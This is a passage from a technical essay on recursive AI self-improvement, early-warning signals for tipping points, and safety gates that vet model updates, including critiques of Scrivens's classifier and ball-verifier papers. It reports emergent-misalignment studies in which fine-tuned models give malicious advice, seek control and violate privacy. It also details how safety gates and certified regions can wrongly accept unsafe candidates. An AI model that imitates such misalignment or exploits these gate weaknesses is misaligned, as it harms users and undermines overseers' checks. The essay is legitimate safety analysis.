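The table uses vσ = 1 per year (the speed of progress times the rate at which problems get harder) and a feedback delay τ of half a year.

| R | Annual growth rate λ | What happens to an extra gain | Share of the gain present a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.39 | halves in 1.8 years | 68% |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | halves in 10 years | 93% |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | doubles in 11 years | 107% |
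| 2 | 0.53 | doubles in 1.3 years | 170% |

Nothing jumps at R = 1. Close to the threshold, Burtsev shows, the growth rate is approximately

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

which passes smoothly through zero. Moving from R = 0.9 to R = 1.1 turns a 7% annual loss into a 7% annual gain. The value vσ = 1 is also generous. Burtsev's own scenarios start with vσ near 0.08, and at that value a gain would take about 87 years to double at R = 1.1.

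Nobody can observe the "extra gain" directly either, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the improvement. Burtsev recommends estimating the recursive gain and the hardness of the frontier over several development cycles, and checking whether each increment of research ability has become more effective at producing the next.

The usual way of measuring progress in research introduces a further error, and it points in an unfortunate direction. The return to research that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the growth rate of efficiency (g_A) over that of research effort (g_R), comes from the equation

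d(ln g_A)/dt = e·g_R − (1 − s)·g_A

where e is how strongly the rate of improvement responds to research effort, and s is how strongly it responds to past improvements. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero and g_A/g_R equals e/(1 − s), the true return. If growth is speeding up, the left side is positive and the measured ratio is lower than the true return (as long as s is below 1). The method therefore underestimates R when progress is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues say that they don't expect the steady-growth assumption to hold if self-improvement takes off, and they list measurement under those conditions as future work.

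R also changes while people try to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Published forecasts don't yet show how predictable self-amplifying improvement is. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are of different events, and neither deadline has passed.

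### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists face a similar problem with lakes, ice sheets and ocean currents, which can change state abruptly when slowly shifting conditions pass a tipping point. Close to many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and it may serve as a warning. The same pattern appears in the table above, where an extra gain takes 1.8 years to fade by half at R = 0.5 and 10 years at R = 0.9.

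Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, describe how to detect it. Near a stable state, a measured quantity z behaves roughly as

dz = −α(z − μ)dt + noise

where μ is its resting value and α its rate of return. Two readings taken a time δ apart have a correlation of e^(−αδ), which approaches 1 as α approaches zero. The variance of z rises as well, in proportion to 1/α. For example, if α falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per week, the correlation between weekly readings rises from 0.61 to 0.95 and the variance grows tenfold. So the larger fluctuations that make a system harder to forecast can also be a sign that it is close to the threshold.

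The method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) fits a straight line and a power law to the measured variance as conditions change. The power law becomes infinite at some future point. The method raises an alarm if the power law fits much better than the line three times in a row. In 100 simulations of a system with two stable states, it raised the alarm before the tipping point every time. It was less good at locating the tipping point, which was at 3.079 on the scale of the changing condition. In one run, the alarm came at 2.702 with an estimate of 3.185. The estimates were least accurate in the runs with the earliest alarms, before 2.4, where they were far too low.

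Those simulations supplied 100 observations at each setting, and the method needs at least ten settings before it can raise an alarm. At that rate it needs at least 1,000 observations, and a laboratory that completes two development cycles a year will never have that many cycles to observe. The laboratory could instead use something it records daily, such as the number of successful experiments, but it would have to show that this number responds to disturbances in the same way as research capability.

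Ashwin and colleagues list four requirements for a useful warning. Outside conditions must change much more slowly than the system responds. The noise must be small enough to leave the system's own dynamics visible. The estimate of stability must be reliable, with a known uncertainty. The forecaster must know how far ahead the trend can be extended. AI development may well fail the first requirement, because staff, computing power and training methods all change within the time that one improvement takes to feed back. The fourth is hard to meet even in simple simulations, since a trend that fits the past very well may not continue. Conditions may reverse before they reach the tipping point, as in some of Burtsev's scenarios, where R peaks and then declines. A different part of the system may also become the least stable one.

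The hardest case that Ashwin and colleagues study is an accelerating cascade, in which a slow system tips and pushes a faster one over its own threshold. There may be a long warning before the slow system tips, but the warning for the fast one can be as short as the slow system's collapse. A possible counterpart in AI is a gradual change in training methods that suddenly makes quick, automated code changes much more effective. A laboratory that monitored only the code changes would have little warning.

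Some transitions give no such warning because the system never loses its stability. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving resting state. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, simulated a simplified Atlantic circulation with the same pattern of freshwater input applied at different speeds. The circulation collapsed in only some runs, but the variance rose in the others too, so the standard indicator raised false alarms. An indicator that accounted for the changing freshwater input separated the two groups better.

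Safety checking could fail in a similar way. Reviewers might recover well from any single surprise and still fall behind if new versions arrived faster than they could learn how each one behaved. Neither study examined AI development, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests a laboratory should track its backlog of checks as well as its rate of progress.

### What a single edit does

Many self-improving systems adjust their weights in small steps, each meant to raise a score. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) derives a condition under which such a step helps on average.

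Let F be the true score and g* its gradient, the direction in which F rises fastest. The system doesn't know g*. It generates some attempts, scores them with its own evaluator and computes an update from the results:

ĝ = ρg* + ξ_G + ξ_V + bias

Here ρ measures how closely the evaluator's scores track the true score. ξ_G is random error from sampling attempts, with variance σ_G², and ξ_V is random error from the evaluator, with variance σ_V². The system then changes its weights by ηĝ, where η is the step size.

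If the slope stayed constant, the step would raise F by ηρ‖g*‖² on average. In fact the slope changes along the way, and L is an upper limit on how sharply it changes. (The Lipschitz constants in certified gates limit how much behaviour itself changes.) The resulting loss is at most η²L/2 times the average squared length of the update. That squared length is ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V², if the bias is negligible and the errors are unrelated to each other and to g*. The average gain is therefore positive whenever

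ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2)(ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

Chojecki calls this the variance inequality. In a hypothetical case where ‖g*‖² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and ηL = 0.1, the inequality holds as long as the two variances add up to less than 9.75. If the steps are five times as large, so that ηL = 0.5, the limit falls to 1.75. Larger steps therefore require a more accurate evaluator, a more consistent generator or both. Chojecki argues that the evaluator is usually easier to improve, for instance by running code or checking proofs instead of having a model judge the output.

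The inequality is a sufficient condition, so a step that violates it may still help. Its assumptions are least likely to hold where a safety reviewer would most want to rely on it. It leaves out the evaluator's bias, even though an evaluator that consistently rewards the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that makes random errors. A model that judges its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes, which breaks the assumption that the two kinds of error are unrelated. Chojecki also expects ρ to fall as a system keeps optimising an imperfect score. F measures capability, so a step can satisfy the inequality and still damage a property that F doesn't measure.

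R appears nowhere in the inequality. A laboratory could satisfy it at every step with an R of 0.3 or of 3.

### Sudden changes during training

The variance inequality assumes that the score changes smoothly with the weights. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the behaviour of language models changes smoothly. In the early 2020s, some reported "emergent abilities" that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from coarse measures, and that finer measures showed steady improvement (recounted in Rao, Gong and colleagues, *An Emergent Mirage*, 2026).

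Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. The underlying skill improved gradually, but a test that only records completed tasks shows a leap. Measuring the individual steps makes the leap easier to forecast. The leap still matters if the steps make up a cyberattack, because the harm also depends on completing all ten.

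Newer work concerns values more than skills. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward carries much less information than a set of written examples.

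Someone who read those training examples would have predicted bad advice about cars, but probably not the bank robbery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for these effects, calls it an open question why models generalise so broadly. It also cites findings that the kind of harm depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice made harmful recommendations.

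The effect also varies across models and random seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds they tried. Three more became misaligned with only one seed. A random seed fixes arbitrary details of a training run, and a developer normally has no reason to prefer one to another. For those three models, a developer could not have predicted from the model, data and method alone whether the edit would be safe.

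Timing also varied with the seed. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe point was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, alignment stayed close to normal until step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. By step 8 the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, an earlier version was still aligned and kept at least 90% of the task performance. That is encouraging for a gate that tests intermediate versions, but a gate that tested only at step 8 would have passed DeepSeek-V3.1 without showing how the model would behave at step 12.

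Rao and colleagues are more sceptical that these changes are deep or sudden. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round quickly made the model misaligned, and 40 examples of sound advice were enough to restore it. It then seemed resistant to further risky advice, but the sound answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar. An earlier study had reported a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn in the first round and none in the later rounds, although the model's behaviour kept changing.

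Their results weaken the claim that misalignment is a clean transition inside the model, like water freezing, but they don't make the effects of edits easier to predict. If a detail such as answer length can decide whether a model recovers, a developer has to forecast the effects of many more details. Part of the apparent suddenness may also come from the measurement. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a gradual decline in alignment scores would look like a jump when answers began to fall below 30.

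Some signals come before the visible change. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the altered models. In some cases the feature revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. A workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a smaller model at every saved point during fine-tuning and found that made-up facts were an early warning sign across domains. A gate could use such signals to trigger closer inspection, but Rao and colleagues' experience with the turn in the weights is a reason to test each signal on new models before relying on it.

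### Whether R makes edits less predictable

All this evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on data that researchers had deliberately made bad, and none of the models was part of a self-amplifying loop. So edits can have surprising effects even when R is far from 1.

The criticality models don't imply that a model's values become more erratic as its laboratory approaches the threshold either, because none of them represents what a system values or how it treats people. Burtsev's model and the model of Cunningham and colleagues are deterministic and smooth, so anyone who knew their parameters exactly could calculate the whole future path, through R = 1 and beyond. Prediction is difficult near the threshold because of errors in the parameters. The Poisson illustration includes chance only by assumption.

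R may also not be directly connected to how hard an edit's effect is to predict, because R describes the whole laboratory, while the effect of an edit depends on the model and the data. A company could raise its R from 0.9 to 1.1 by clearing a backlog of experiments and still make the same kinds of edit. Another company could stay at 0.3 while training its models in ways that nobody had tried.

None of these works measures whether the effects of single edits become harder to predict as R rises. A laboratory could test this by having its staff record the safety results they expect before testing each new version, then comparing their errors with estimates of R over several years. Even a clear correlation would not prove that feedback was the cause, because more capable models might be harder to predict for other reasons. The hypothesis that self-modification grows less predictable near the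 threshold is therefore well supported for long-range forecasts of capability but untested for the behaviour of the next version.

### Three pressures on a safety gate

If rapid self-improvement does make safety checks less reliable, it most likely does so by changing the work a gate has to do. It can send any gate more candidates per month, make the changes larger or stranger, and leave less time for each check.

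The number of candidates matters because each check is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a gate has a false acceptance rate of 1% and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one unsafe candidate in a month is about 10% if ten arrive and 63% if 100 arrive. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are not the same as candidates, and most code has little to do with safety, but all of it still has to be checked.

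Larger changes require a more accurate evaluator, as the variance inequality shows for steps in a model's weights. An evaluator can also miss unfamiliar kinds of change entirely. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned models a standard test of compliance with harmful requests, and it gave no strong signal. The models had started to give harmful answers to innocent questions, which the test did not measure. An evaluator's past accuracy is good evidence of how well it will judge similar changes, but weaker evidence of how well it will judge new kinds.

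Time limits how much evidence a gate can collect. In the earlier example of file deletions, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below 1%. Thirty clean runs would only put it below about 9.5%, with the same confidence. If a laboratory received ten times as many candidates but kept the same testing budget, it could give each one only 30 runs instead of 300, and it would have ten times as many decisions to get right. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that a sudden rise in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

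None of the three pressures depends on R being above 1. A laboratory well below the threshold can produce all of them by hiring more people and buying more computers, while one at R = 1.1, where an extra gain takes 11 years to double, might face little pressure at first. All three can be measured from a laboratory's records without estimating R.

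## Gates with an error budget and certified safe regions

A gate with a fixed false acceptance rate will eventually let an unsafe candidate through if enough unsafe candidates arrive. A developer can make the gate stricter as candidates accumulate, but a stricter gate also rejects more safe ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines whether any gate can keep the total risk limited without stopping improvement.

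Scrivens compares two kinds of gate. A classifier uses evidence about a candidate, such as test scores or the weights themselves, to label it safe or unsafe. A ball verifier starts from an incumbent that is safe by some margin, calculates how far the weights can move before that margin is used up, and accepts only candidates within that distance. Scrivens argues that classifiers must fail in the long run but ball verifiers need not. The mathematics for classifiers is sound under its assumptions, but the comparison between the two gates is much weaker than it looks.

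### Two demands and the bound that connects them

Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate for the n-th candidate and TPRₙ its true acceptance rate. Scrivens makes two demands:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first demand keeps the total risk finite. If the gate's errors are independent and none is certain, the gate has some chance, possibly small, of never accepting an unsafe candidate, however long the system runs. The second demand means the gate never stops accepting safe candidates as long as they keep coming.

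The proof that these demands conflict uses one quantity, w(x), which is how many times likelier the evidence x is to come from a safe candidate than from an unsafe one. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so that unsafe candidates can also produce any evidence that safe ones produce. Suppose the gate accepts whenever x falls in some set A. Then δ is the probability that an unsafe candidate's evidence falls in A, and TPR is the same probability for a safe candidate. TPR can also be written as an average over unsafe candidates, counting w(x) when x is in A and zero otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most

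TPR ≤ K√δ

where K² is the average of w² over unsafe candidates. Now let the gate get stricter according to δₙ = c/nᵖ. Each TPRₙ is then at most K√c/n^(p/2), and these terms have a finite sum if p is greater than 2.

For p between 1 and 2, Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality, a more general version of the same step:

TPR ≤ C·δ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α

Here C is the α-th root of the average of w^α. If that average is finite for a large enough α, then β is close enough to 1 that pβ > 1, and the sum is again finite. So whenever δₙ falls as a power of n and the total risk is finite, the sum of the true acceptance rates is also finite.

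The limit can be severe. Suppose the evidence is a single normally distributed score, and safe candidates score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. Then K is about 1.65. With δₙ = 0.01/n³, the true acceptance rates add up to at most 0.43, so on average the gate will accept less than one safe candidate ever.

Scrivens lists several exceptions. The most important is a schedule that falls more slowly than any of these powers, such as δₙ = 1/(n ln² n). Its total risk is still finite, but with bell-shaped scores the best classifier's true acceptance rates add up to infinity, so it meets both requirements. The impossibility result therefore applies to a family of schedules, and isn't a general law about classifiers. The result also fails if the evidence separates safe from unsafe candidates perfectly, or if the developer restricts changes in advance to a set known to be safe.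 It may not apply when the possible changes are discrete, as edits to prompts and code are.

The proof also assumes that the mix of candidates stays the same. Scrivens extends it to a changing mix, for a fixed α, but makes an algebra mistake. The paper gives the condition as p > α, whereas its own formula for β gives p > α/(α − 1). For α = 3, p only has to exceed 1.5 rather than 3.

### What a finite budget allows

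No laboratory will check infinitely many candidates, so the finite case matters more in practice. Suppose N candidates arrive and the risk budget, the sum of all the false acceptance rates, is B. For a given false acceptance rate, the best possible classifier accepts candidates whose w is above some threshold. Splitting the budget evenly is optimal, because each further increase in δ buys a smaller increase in TPR. For bell-shaped scores whose means lie Δ standard deviations apart, the true acceptance rates then add up to

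U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With Δ = 1, B = 1 and 100 candidates, each candidate is allowed a false acceptance rate of 0.01. The threshold must then be 2.33 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 1.33 above the average safe score. Only 9.2% of safe candidates score that high, so the gate accepts about 9 out of 100. With a million candidates, the allowed rate falls to one in a million and the gate accepts about 87, which is only about nine times as many acceptances from ten thousand times as many candidates.

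The result depends heavily on the separation Δ. The table applies Scrivens's formula to four values of Δ, with a budget of 1. Its second column shows how often a randomly chosen safe candidate would score higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

| Separation Δ | Safe candidate scores higher | Accepted out of 100 | Accepted out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 9.2 | 87 |
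| 2 | 92% | 37 | 2,950 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95 | 226,000 |

A developer with a very good evaluator could therefore run a classifier for a long time. But the last column depends on the two distributions being bell-shaped even in their extreme tails, and few developers will have enough data to check this.

These totals count acceptances as if every candidate were safe and risk as if every candidate were unsafe. If half of 100 candidates are safe and Δ is 1, the gate accepts on average about 4.6 safe candidates and 0.5 unsafe ones. A budget of 1 is also generous, because the gate would accept one unsafe candidate on average if all of them were unsafe. With a budget of 0.01, a million candidates yield only about two acceptances at Δ = 1.

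The developer also has to know the false acceptance rate to budget for it. By the same arithmetic as in the file-deletion example, a gate would have to reject all of about three million known unsafe candidates to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in a million. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a way to certify the error rate of a judge model, even on attempts to trick a model into harmful answers. But the certificate doesn't cover changes in the distribution of cases, which a self-modifying system is likely to cause.

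### Eighteen classifiers that failed

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested classifiers on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. Each candidate was a copy of the network with random changes, typically about 0.01 per parameter. When the original network was safe, about 19% of the modified copies were also safe.

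Three of the gates were designed for the task and ran for 500 steps. A network trained once on 200 labelled examples accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones. A network retrained every 50 steps soon rejected everything. An adaptive gate accepted 9% of unsafe candidates and only 5% of safe ones. The other fifteen were standard classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, each trained on 1,000 examples. Some used 13 summary statistics, others all 240 parameters, and the rest both. A deep network classified its training examples perfectly, but on new candidates its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to 66.

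Scrivens counts all eighteen as failures, and they did fail as gates for this robot. But a finite experiment cannot show that an infinite sum diverges. The standard classifiers had fixed thresholds, so their false acceptance rates never fell, and any such gate fails the first demand over an unlimited run. In another test, with artificial data and Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe candidates and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counts it as a failure for the same reason.

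The classifiers in these experiments could learn little from the evidence they had. In three other simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091, which is close to guessing. On one of them, a running robot, all five classifiers accepted a slightly larger share of the unsafe candidates than of the safe ones. A language model's developer may have much better evidence, for example from watching a candidate work on thousands of tasks.

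### Building a certified region

To build the region, Scrivens first looks for a controller that avoids every obstacle on 100 fixed routes. Its safety margin m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on any of the routes. The Lipschitz constant L limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit change in the parameters. If a candidate's parameters θ differ from the incumbent's parameters θ₀ by less than

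r = m/L

then its path shifts by less than L × m/L = m, which is too little to reach an obstacle. The gate only has to measure the distance between two lists of numbers. The accepted candidates form a ball of radius r around the incumbent.

The best controller had a margin of 0.326. Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 small changes, taking the steepest response and multiplying it by 2.5 for caution, which gave 44.57. The safe radius is therefore 0.326/44.57 = 0.0073. All 200 random candidates drawn from within this radius were safe. Checking a candidate's distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the candidate took 410 milliseconds.

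Sampling can miss the steepest response, so Scrivens also calculated L from the equations of motion, for controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters. For the largest controller, L was 8.5 when sampled and 6,533 when calculated, which shrank the radius from 0.024 to 0.00003. Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional when it uses these larger constants. But they come from the sensitivity of the incumbent's own path, and the appendix doesn't show that the same limit holds throughout the ball. Even if the limit did hold there, the guarantee would cover only the fixed routes, so a robot starting somewhere else could still hit an obstacle.

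### Moving the region by re-verification

A system confined to one ball soon stops improving. In one test, Scrivens let the controller improve its performance inside its ball. Performance rose by about 3%, and the controller ended up almost at the edge.

The remedy is to repeat the full safety check at the best point reached, measure a new margin and a new L there, and draw a new ball. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. Ten rounds raised the obstacle-avoiding robot's performance by about 10%. The margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 as faster routes passed closer to the obstacles, and the radius of the ball fell from 0.050 to 0.007.

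On a simulated robot arm, the margin grew from round to round, and Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer. But "safe" on that task meant earning a reward of at least −20, so a higher reward was safer by definition. When Scrivens added obstacles around the arm, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped rising about halfway through. One of the five runs with obstacles also accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks. A correct margin and a valid L would have made that impossible, so at least one of them was wrong despite the added caution.

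Re-verification allows large changes, but each new ball needs a full safety check. Using balls therefore reduces the number of full checks but does not eliminate them, and each ball is only as reliable as the check at its centre.

### GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B

Scrivens changed only 147,456 parameters, in small matrices added to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model counted as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value of 16.3 after fine-tuning. A model under that limit could still help a user commit fraud.

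Scrivens estimated L at 0.168 from 100 random probes and a safety factor of 5. The formula then gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the vector of added parameters. The experiment therefore tested a radius chosen by hand rather than the one from the formula.

All 50 candidates inside the capped ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported true acceptance rate of 0.352 is 50/142, the share of safe candidates in the test that lay inside the ball, so it depends on how many points Scrivens sampled on each side of the boundary. The eight unsafe candidates lay more than 1.5 radii (about 3.8 units) from the centre. If any of them was within 97 units of the centre, the estimate of L was too low.

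Random probes are also a poor way to find the steepest direction among 147,456 parameters. If perplexity changes roughly linearly over short distances, a typical random probe picks up only about 1/384 of the steepest slope, where 384 is the square root of the number of parameters. The largest of 100 probes would pick up about 0.7%, so multiplying by 5 would still leave L nearly 30 times too small. Training, unlike random probing, selects for directions that change behaviour.

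Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The ball had a radius of 0.011, and 158 of the steps stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 each led to a full safety check of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. Scrivens reports zero detected violations, but the procedure saved time by not running the prompts on the 158 steps inside the balls.

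A repeat of the experiment with 50 prompts went worse. The ball accepted 151 steps, the full check rejected 20 of the other 49, and the final model scored 0.98, which did not count as safe. Scrivens describes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check. But the final model could have been unsafe only if training continued from a rejected version or a ball contained an unsafe candidate.

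The reason may be that Scrivens calculated the radius of 0.011 with a margin of 1, which is too large. The scores appear to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely, so a score of 0.98 on 50 prompts means one failure. If a single failure makes a model unsafe, the margin is at most 0.02. With a margin of 0.02, the same formula gives a radius of about 0.0002.

### When safety ends at a cliff

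A Lipschitz constant is most useful when behaviour changes gradually, but safety in language models may change abruptly. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open models and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing near the original weights. Beyond a certain distance, their safety collapsed almost at once, while their general abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region of weights where a model stays safe a "safety basin". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this picture of a flat interior and an abrupt edge.

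Suppose a model's refusal rate stays at 100% until its weights have moved one unit, then drops to zero within the next 0.01 units. Measurements near the centre would show no change, so an L estimated from them would give an unsafe radius that extends past the drop. An L that allowed for the drop would have to be at least 100, and with a margin of 1 the certified radius would be only 0.01, even though the drop starts one unit away.

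The distance to the edge of the safe region also depends on the direction in which the weights change. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model tolerates much larger changes along the direction in which safety training had moved its weights than along harmful directions. A safe radius measured with random changes can therefore be far too large for a candidate trained on harmful data.

### Regions from calculated bounds

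A developer can avoid sampling by calculating limits on what any set of weights in a region could do. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows each weight to vary within its own interval. The method calculates the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer to find limits on the network's output. An optimiser then widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst possible result still meets the requirement. Any training method may then propose an update, and a weight that leaves its interval is moved back to the nearest permitted value.

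Certifying a region has a statistical advantage over checking candidates one by one. For each test example, the method bounds the worst result that any weights in the region could produce. If the developer fixes the region before averaging these bounds over fresh examples, that one average covers every candidate in the region, however many there are. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction for chance is 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who uses a classifier instead has to divide the risk budget among the candidates.

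However, the bounds get looser with every layer, so a deep network's early layers may have almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small image networks and, for larger models, changed only a final layer on top of a frozen network. They certified accuracy on an earlier task, so the results concern forgetting more than dangerous behaviour. A large region isn't always useful. In one test on handwritten digits, a network confined to its region reached only 20% accuracy on the next task, compared with 73% when the region was shaped with some data from that task.

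*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to agents in small grid worlds, where a list of forbidden moves defines safety. The agent gives each possible move a probability and takes the likeliest. If a position has k safe moves with a combined probability above k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe moves together have less than 1/(k + 1), so the agent chooses a safe move. *SafeAdapt* certifies a region of weights in which this holds at every dangerous position.

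In one experiment, agents learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then were retrained after the holes were moved. After ordinary retraining, 10% of runs on the original lake were safe, compared with 60% using a common method for reducing forgetting and 100% using the certified region. All three methods solved the new lake. However, the guarantee covers only the holes on the old lake and requires a finite list of positions with every unsafe move labelled. It also does not ensure that the region contains any policy that is good at the new task.

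Nobody has yet obtained useful limits of this kind for a whole modern language model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while limiting how strongly their outputs could respond to their inputs. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted 21% of words or word fragments correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. Sensitivity to weights is closely related to sensitivity to inputs, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The models' outputs responded much less strongly than these limits allow, but a certificate has to use the limit.

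Scrivens gives a formula for language models with much smaller constants. For GPT-2, it yields a radius of 0.00018 per layer, about 14,000 times smaller than the radius in the experiment. Even this radius may be too large, because the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the sensitivities of all the later layers, but the final check omits that product. If each later layer could double a disturbance, the missing factor for the first of Qwen's 28 layers would be about 134 million.

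### Whether the ball escapes the impossibility

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use "verification, not classification". Neither paper tests that conclusion by applying the theorem to the ball verifier, but their definitions and figures are enough to do so.

A ball verifier is a binary rule that accepts a candidate if its distance from the incumbent is below r. Scrivens says the bound applies to every binary rule, however the developer arrived at it. Under the overlap assumption, a rule that never accepts an unsafe candidate can never accept a safe one either. A certified ball contains safe candidates and no unsafe ones, so the assumption is false there and the theorem doesn't apply. Scrivens's own list of exceptions includes restricting changes to a subspace that has already been verified.

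The ball is possible because the developer has information that the classifiers lacked. The developer has simulated the incumbent on every route, measured its margin and found a limit on how fast behaviour can change. A classifier given the candidate's distance from the incumbent and the value of r could apply the same rule. Scrivens's comparison with other methods also suggests that this kind of extra information matters. Two gates from research on safe reinforcement learning accepted unsafe candidates when they could run only short simulations. With access to the full safety check, they accepted no unsafe candidates and still accepted some safe ones.

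The two kinds of gate were also tested on very different candidates. The classifiers judged candidates that changed each of 240 parameters by about 0.01, a step of 0.01 × √240, or about 0.15. The ball's radius was 0.0073, roughly one twentieth of that. By Scrivens's formula, the chance that such a candidate falls inside the ball is about 10⁻²⁶⁸. This matches the paper's results, in which the ball accepted no candidates at the classifiers' step size.

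The ball's reported 500 acceptances out of 500 came from changes 30 times smaller. All 500 candidates were inside the ball and therefore safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. The theory paper's headline comparison for a million candidates, 87 acceptances for a classifier against about 500,000 for a ball, has the same flaw because it counts acceptances and ignores the size of each change. A system could make 500,000 accepted changes and never move more than 0.0073 from where it started.

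A fair comparison would give both gates the same candidates and the same number of full safety checks, then measure how much the system improved and how often it became unsafe. Neither paper reports such a comparison. Ball verifiers may still do well in one, particularly when training takes many small steps and a full check takes a lot of time or compute.

### Both gates under the three pressures

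A classifier accepts a smaller share of safe candidates as the number of candidates grows. With Δ = 1 and a budget of 1, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 cuts that share from 9.2% to 1.8%. With a ball, one full check covers any number of candidates inside it. If the candidates keep moving in one direction, covering a distance D takes at least D/r balls, each with its own check. When the ball shrank seventeenfold in the robot-arm experiment, the same progress therefore took at least seventeen times as many checks.

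Larger or stranger changes can make a classifier unsafe without warning, because its measured false acceptance rate may no longer apply. A ball verifier rejects changes that are too large, which is safer than wrongly accepting them, provided its L is valid and its full check measures the right thing. In practice, those rejections could stop improvement altogether. Many changes also have no meaningful distance from the incumbent. The weight edit that Fan and colleagues' household agent made to itself could in principle fall inside a ball, but a new tool, a rewritten prompt or a successor with a different architecture could not, so a developer would need another kind of check for those.

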